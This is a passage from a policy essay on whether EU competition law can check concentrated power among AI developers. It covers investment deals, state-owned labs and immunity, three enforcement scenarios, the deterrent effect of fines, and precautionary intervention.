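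The recent deals that ICLE lists fit this description fairly well. OpenAI, long Microsoft's partner, announced a partnership with Amazon in February 2026. Anthropic, which already had Amazon as a major investor, was to receive up to $40 billion from Google. But OpenAI depended much more on Microsoft in its early years, and Microsoft was its exclusive cloud provider until January 2025. In the DMA High Level Group's *Joint paper by the members of the HLG on Artificial Intelligence*, published in December 2025, EU digital regulators express concern about gatekeepers that combine exclusive partnerships with exclusive access to their own users' data. Barnett's argument is weakest for deals with both features.

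Non-exclusive deals can also weaken competition. Google sells Gemini in competition with Anthropic's Claude, so a large stake in Anthropic gives Google a share of the profits from customers it loses to Claude. That may reduce Google's incentive to compete, even if Anthropic remains free to buy computing power elsewhere. Merger control would apply to such a stake only if it gave the investor control of the company. The Commission could still use Article 101 against restrictive terms in the contract, or Article 102 if the investor were dominant and abused its position. But it would have to find and prove the harm after the companies had signed.

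### Developers with ties to a state

A private AI developer is almost certain to be an undertaking, because it offers goods or services on a market. Public ownership does not change this. In Höfner (1991), the Court of Justice held that the German federal employment office was an undertaking when it found jobs for executives, because private recruiters did the same work. In 1994, the court held that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, was not an undertaking, because its control and supervision of airspace was an exercise of public authority.

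A state laboratory could be an undertaking for only some of its work. If it sold access to a model, Article 102 could apply to those sales. If it built a model only for the country's armed forces, the law would probably not apply, even to the laboratory's purchases of chips. In its 2006 judgment in FENIN, a case about Spanish hospitals, the Court of Justice held that buying goods is not an economic activity if the buyer uses them for a non-economic purpose. A government could therefore buy a large part of the world's AI chips for such a purpose without becoming an undertaking.

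State immunity is a separate defence, but it does not cover a state's commercial acts. The 2023 paper by Hua and Belfield cites a Commission decision of December 1984 on aluminium imports from Eastern Europe. Western European producers had agreed to buy up the metal that the Soviet Union and its allies offered in the West, which kept cheap imports from undercutting them. The sellers were state trading organisations, and some of them argued that they were part of the state under socialist law. The Commission replied that immunity protects acts of government and that these organisations were engaged in trade. The decision came years after the agreements had ended, and the Commission found an infringement but imposed no fines.

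UNCTAD's *Model Law on Competition* (2017), a United Nations template for national laws, treats state-owned companies similarly. It counts companies that a state created or controls as enterprises if they engage in commercial activities. Selling access to an AI model would normally be commercial, even if the seller were a ministry. It is harder to classify cases in which a government gives a model to its allies, or withholds it, as part of its foreign policy.

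Common ownership can also affect how the law applies. When the Commission reviewed a nuclear joint venture between France's EDF and China's CGN in 2016, it added the turnover of other Chinese state-owned energy companies to CGN's because it was not satisfied that the companies were independent of one another. If it took the same approach to two AI laboratories owned by the same state, more of their deals would meet the turnover thresholds for merger review. But Article 101, which prohibits cartels, might not apply to an agreement between them, because they would count as a single company.

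A private company may have a defence if a state forced it to act. In Ladbroke Racing (1997), the Court of Justice held that Articles 101 and 102 apply only to conduct that companies adopt on their own initiative, so a company does not infringe them if national law leaves it no choice. Government encouragement is not enough. The judgment concerned the law of a member state, and the effect of a foreign government's order is less settled. In an American case, buyers had won about $147 million from Chinese makers of vitamin C that fixed export prices, but in 2021 an appeals court ordered the case dismissed because Chinese law had required the price fixing. An AI developer could similarly argue that its own government had forbidden it to supply European customers.

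Even without immunity, a state can make a case harder to pursue. The Commission opened formal proceedings against Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled gas company, in September 2012. A week later, Russia decreed that strategic companies must get permission before giving information to foreign authorities. The Commission continued its case, and in 2018 Gazprom accepted binding commitments on its sales in Central and Eastern Europe but paid no fine. The Commission had leverage because Gazprom needed European customers and had contracts and pipelines in Europe. The Commission would have much less leverage over a state-run AI laboratory with no business in Europe.

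Political pressure, unlike immunity, leaves the Commission's legal powers intact. In early September 2025 the Commission was ready to fine Google for favouring its own services in online advertising technology. According to press reports, it delayed the decision after Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič objected, while the EU was waiting for the United States to lower its tariffs on European cars. On 5 September the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion. President Trump responded the same day by threatening a trade investigation to cancel out the penalty.

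Google is a private company and could not claim immunity, yet its home government intervened on its behalf. Hua and Belfield's distinction between private and state-linked developers leaves out this kind of protection. Such pressure affects the Commission's independence, which they include under detection, rather than its jurisdiction. It may well grow if governments see leadership in AI as a national interest. *AI regulation*, an article on the international contest over AI rules, describes governments using regulation to promote such interests while companies sometimes try to capture it. In the Google case, the pressure seems to have caused a delay of only a few days, but if pressure led the Commission not to open a case at all, outsiders would find that much harder to discover.

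## Judging whole scenarios, from a dominant firm to a decisive lead

In the Verfassungsblog post, Hua and Belfield judge each variable with the others held constant, but a real case involves all of them at once. One way to combine them is to choose a value for every variable, note how each value affects each of the four conditions, and then check whether the values change one another's effects.

A successful case needs all four conditions, so averaging the results would be a mistake. For example, even perfect evidence would not help against a developer that the law does not cover. If each condition independently had an 80% chance of holding, all four would hold only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

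The table applies this method to three futures invented for illustration, which do not come from Hua and Belfield. In the first, a private firm dominates the market while AI progresses gradually and computing power is scarce. In the second, rapid progress gives a private firm a decisive lead, meaning that other developers cannot realistically catch up. In the third, a foreign state directs the developer.

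| Condition | Dominant firm | Decisive lead | State-directed developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | Holds, because the firm sells services in the EU | Holds while the firm's conduct affects EU markets | Holds for ordinary sales, but may fail if the state uses the AI for public purposes or orders the conduct |
| Loopholes | Weak, because investments, hiring deals and supply contracts can escape merger review | Weak, because new kinds of conduct may fit no existing rule | Weak, because an agreement between two laboratories of the same state may fall outside Article 101 |
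| Detection | Mostly holds, because regulators can measure compute, and rivals complain | Doubtful, because evidence dates quickly and the firm can keep its best systems private | Weak, because the state can forbid the developer to hand over records |
| Remedy | Holds if the Commission acts early, since it can order access to compute or a sale of data centres | Fails if rivals have gone before an order takes effect | Weak if the developer has no assets or customers in the EU |
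| **Fails first** | **Loopholes** | **Remedy** | **Jurisdiction** |

If the dominant firm signed contracts for most of the AI chips due on the market over the next three years, the Commission would probably hear about it within days. Merger control would not apply, because buying chips gives the firm no control over another company. Article 102 might apply if the Commission could prove that the contracts were an abuse. This leaves a partial gap in the law from the day the firm signs, and any remedy would become less effective over the following years. Gradual AI progress would give the Commission somewhat more time to act, and it could order the firm to release chips it had not yet used.

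If one developer has a decisive lead, enforcement may come too late to restore competition. The WhatsApp order, which was fast by the Commission's standards, took about six months. If a leading developer unlawfully cut off the companies that relied on its model, six months of rapid progress could leave them too far behind for restored access to help, and fining the developer would not restore their position.

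The leader may also have broken no law, since EU law does not forbid a lead won on merit. This would not count as a loophole either, because legislators never meant to forbid success. All four conditions could therefore hold while one company gained the kind of concentrated power that Hua and Belfield worry about in their 2023 abstract. This is a serious limit of the framework, and faster enforcement would not remove it.

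EU competition law is hardest to enforce against a state-directed developer. State ownership alone does not protect it, but jurisdiction becomes doubtful once the developer serves foreign policy instead of customers, and without jurisdiction the other three conditions no longer matter.

Real companies can fall between these scenarios. Six of the seven gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) are American, and the Italian think tank IAI notes that the US government is willing to treat enforcement against them as a trade provocation. A dominant American developer might therefore have some of the same protection as a state-directed one.

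### When a fine stops being a deterrent

Even against the dominant firm, the remedy depends on timing. An invented example shows how quickly unlawful conduct can become worthwhile despite the fine.

Suppose a firm has a yearly turnover of €200 billion, so its fine is capped at 10%, or €20 billion. Its unlawful conduct earns it an extra €6 billion a year. If the firm cares only about money, the conduct is worthwhile whenever the gain exceeds the fine multiplied by the probability of having to pay it.

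| Duration of the conduct | Gain | Probability of the maximum fine that would match the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | €3 billion | 15% |
| 1 year | €6 billion | 30% |
| 2 years | €12 billion | 60% |
| 3 years and 4 months | €20 billion | 100% |
| 7 years | €42 billion | None |

After seven years, the firm would be €22 billion better off even if it were certain to pay the maximum fine. Seven years is plausible, since the Google Shopping investigation alone took more than six. If the Commission stopped the conduct after six months, a 15% chance of the same fine would cancel out the gain.

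But the 15% figure is too optimistic, because a fine for six months of infringement would rarely reach the cap. The highest rate is 30% of the product's yearly sales for each year of infringement, so those sales would have to be about €133 billion for the fine to reach €20 billion after half a year. If they were €40 billion, the fine would be €6 billion before any adjustments, and the firm would need to expect a 50% chance of paying it.

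The example also leaves out costs that would help deter the firm. Customers and rivals could sue for damages, although a company that never got started would find it hard to prove what it had lost. If the firm ignored an order, periodic penalties at the 5% maximum would cost it about €27 million a day, more than the roughly €16 million a day it earns from the conduct. Periodic penalties don't cover the years before the order, which is another reason to issue the order early.

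Other omissions make deterrence look stronger than it is. After the conduct stops, the firm may keep the customers it gained, and it can use the money for years before it pays a fine. An AI firm could spend those profits on chips and research, so a few billion euros early on might be worth much more than the same sum later.

### Whether the Commission acts early enough

Cristina Caffarra, an antitrust economist at the Centre for Economic Policy Research, thinks EU enforcement comes far too late. At a conference in Brussels on 13 May 2025, she said that cases against the large technology companies had achieved "absolutely nothing in terms of starting the dialogue". She thought long procedures, limited tools and the companies' size were neutralising the DMA, according to Brussels Signal's *EU tech law struggles to cope with Big Tech behemoths*.

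A Commission spokesperson replied the next day that the Commission regularly engaged with gatekeepers. The spokesperson pointed to compliance workshops, one already held for Booking.com and others planned for six more companies. The Commission also cited its investigations and its April 2025 decisions, in which it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the DMA and gave them 60 days to comply.

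This reply mostly lists activities and doesn't show that rivals gained customers or that users got a better choice, which is what Caffarra was asking about. The fines were also far below the DMA's cap, which is likewise 10% of worldwide turnover for a first infringement. But "absolutely nothing" goes too far. The Commission had also specified how Apple must make its iPhone software work with other companies' devices, and in 2026 it ordered Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants. The WhatsApp order supports the DMA only indirectly, because the Commission issued it under ordinary antitrust law.

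In January 2026, Competition Commissioner Teresa Ribera defended the Commission's approach to the DMA, saying that it was enforcing the law discreetly and through continuing dialogue with the companies (Corlin, 2026, *EU Competition chief defends 'discreet' handling of big tech cases*). In the example above, a quiet settlement after six months would do more good than a record fine after seven years. The drawback is that outsiders can't tell how many such settlements there are or how much the companies conceded, and other firms never see anyone pay a penalty.

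### What scenarios can and cannot tell a regulator

Judging variables one at a time can give the wrong answer when they interact. A monopolist's market power may be easier to prove, and if AI progress is gradual, the Commission would have time to use that advantage. If progress is rapid, the monopolist might also have the best tools for hiding its conduct and the most money for lobbying, so its dominance could make enforcement harder. The effect of compute can also change, because if a new algorithm let one developer match its rivals with a tenth of the chips, a regulator who counted chips would miss its lead.

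The 2022 post also doesn't weight the conditions or assign probabilities to the scenarios, so its "many" scenarios need not be likely ones. Suppose the law works in eight of ten scenarios. If each of those eight has a 2% chance of happening and the other two have a 42% chance each, the law will probably fail. The count also depends on how finely someone divides the future. Six variables with three values each give 729 combinations, and splitting one value into two would add 243 more without making any outcome likelier.

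A defender of the method can reply that its purpose is to find weak points, which doesn't require a forecast. A building inspector doesn't have to estimate the chance of a fire before asking someone to unlock a fire exit. Similarly, the Commission can see that it has no ready-made terms for access to a model its owner has never shared, even if it doesn't know when AI will speed up.

This reply is convincing for cheap precautions and less so for expensive ones. Drafting model access terms might take a small team a few months. Keeping enough engineers on staff to investigate a rapid take-off would cost far more, and the Commission would have to decide whether other cases needed them first. That decision requires at least a rough idea of which scenarios are likely. The Commission can partly avoid the problem by choosing measures that help in several scenarios. Faster interim measures, for instance,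 would help against both the dominant firm and the decisive lead, though they would do little about a state-directed laboratory.

The expert survey in *Governing rapid technological change* provides some of the missing judgements about likelihood. Researchers from the Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki ran it in mid-2024 as a Policy Delphi, a multi-round survey meant to bring out disagreements over policy as well as consensus. They invited 203 experts, of whom 29 took part. Twenty-two answered the first round, 19 answered the second, and 12 answered both.

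Eighteen of 22 experts thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, leaving gaps in regulation. A slight majority named the concentration of power in AI companies among the most prominent risks to democratic societies. In the second round, 80% rejected continued reliance on self-regulation by industry, and the experts strongly supported stricter antitrust rules for gatekeepers. Of the ways to keep the EU's AI Act up to date, they gave the highest rating to providing enough resources for the authorities that enforce it.

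These answers suggest that regulators should not plan only for gradual progress, but the answers are weak evidence about any particular scenario. Governments could fall behind even if AI advanced steadily, so the question about speed does not measure the chance of a rapid take-off. Only two people from industry took part in the first round and one in the second, which may have increased support for regulation. The researchers also let new experts join in the second round and did not share the full results of the first, so participants had little chance to revise their views in response to one another's answers.

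### Acting before the harm is certain

Hua and Belfield identify where enforcement might fail but do not say how much evidence an authority should have before it acts. Ioannis Lianos, a competition law scholar, addresses that question in *Synthetic futures and competition law* (2025). Lianos starts from the usual method, in which an authority compares the harm from stopping harmless conduct with the harm from allowing harmful conduct. If the second mistake would do nine times as much harm as the first, for example, the authority should step in once the probability that the conduct is harmful exceeds 10%.

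Lianos argues that this method can break down for technologies such as AI. Sometimes nobody can estimate the probability of an outcome, or even knows what the possible outcomes are. Markets with strong feedback may also change suddenly and irreversibly, and an average hides rare but very large harms. He therefore recommends the precautionary principle, under which a serious threat can justify action before proof is complete. An authority would accept more false alarms to miss fewer real dangers. It would start with limited measures and adjust them as it learned more.

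How far it should go depends on what it knows:

- If it knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, it can judge each case in the ordinary way, perhaps with adjusted standards of evidence.
- If it knows the outcomes but not the probabilities, it can sort conduct into classes by how dangerous it is and require companies in the riskier classes to show that their conduct is safe.
- If it has no evidence about what might happen, and the harm would be impossible or very costly to contain, it may even prohibit the activity.

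The dominant firm scenario mostly fits the ordinary approach because the Commission has seen similar conduct before. The decisive lead scenario is closer to the other two cases because the harm might be irreversible.

Research on pricing algorithms shows why an authority might not want to wait for the evidence to mature. In 2015 the economist Bruno Salcedo showed in theory how such algorithms could lead to monopoly prices. Calvano and colleagues then ran computer simulations, and Assad and colleagues later studied German petrol stations and concluded that widespread use of the algorithms could make collusion easier. In 2023 Assad and colleagues still described the research as at a very early stage. But acting sooner would have meant relying on fragile evidence. As Lianos notes, the economist Timo Klein found that many of the simulation results did not hold when the assumptions were changed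 slightly.

The proposed ban is the hardest proposal to defend, because it applies the strongest measure where the evidence is weakest. It would probably also need new legislation. Lianos himself reports that the EU's Court of Justice rejects "purely hypothetical" effects on competition, though it seems to accept anything stronger, and nobody can describe the effects of the activity that would be banned. Requiring companies to show that their conduct is safe would be a smaller step, since gatekeepers already have to show how they comply with the DMA.

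Barnett objects to early action more generally, criticising regulators for opening investigations into a young AI market before they can identify any significant harm to competition. Lianos replies to this kind of objection that precaution can protect innovation by keeping several lines of development open. He adds that an authority deciding whether to act can count the benefits it would prevent as a harm.

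That answers the objection in principle, but Barnett and Lianos would still disagree about actual deals. If Barnett is right that new developers need the large platforms' money, blocking partnerships between them would prevent some of the innovation that Lianos wants to protect. On either view, a temporary order that keeps rivals' access open is easier to justify than a ban on investment, because the Commission can lift the order if the danger turns out to be small.

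### Recommendations

Hua and Belfield recommend fairly little. They end the 2022 post by saying that specialists in AI governance and competition law must work together, and they hope others will use their framework. They are more specific about computing power in the 2023 workshop paper, where they ask regulators to consider its importance for AI when choosing cases and in existing enforcement work. They also want people in AI governance to press for this. In their 2021 article, they advise on how AI companies can cooperate for safety with less risk of breaking competition law.

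Several other measures follow from their analysis, although they do not propose them in these works:

- The Commission could prepare interim orders for AI markets in advance, including a way to set the price of access to a model that no rival has used before.
- Legislators could let the Commission review very large investments and computing contracts even when the buyer gains no control over another company. This would close the gap that fails first with the dominant firm, but it would also delay many harmless deals.
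- The Commission could regularly ask the large cloud providers how much computing power each AI developer uses, so that it would not have to start measuring after a complaint.

None of these would do much about a state-directed developer that sells nothing in Europe. Governments would have to negotiate with the state behind it.
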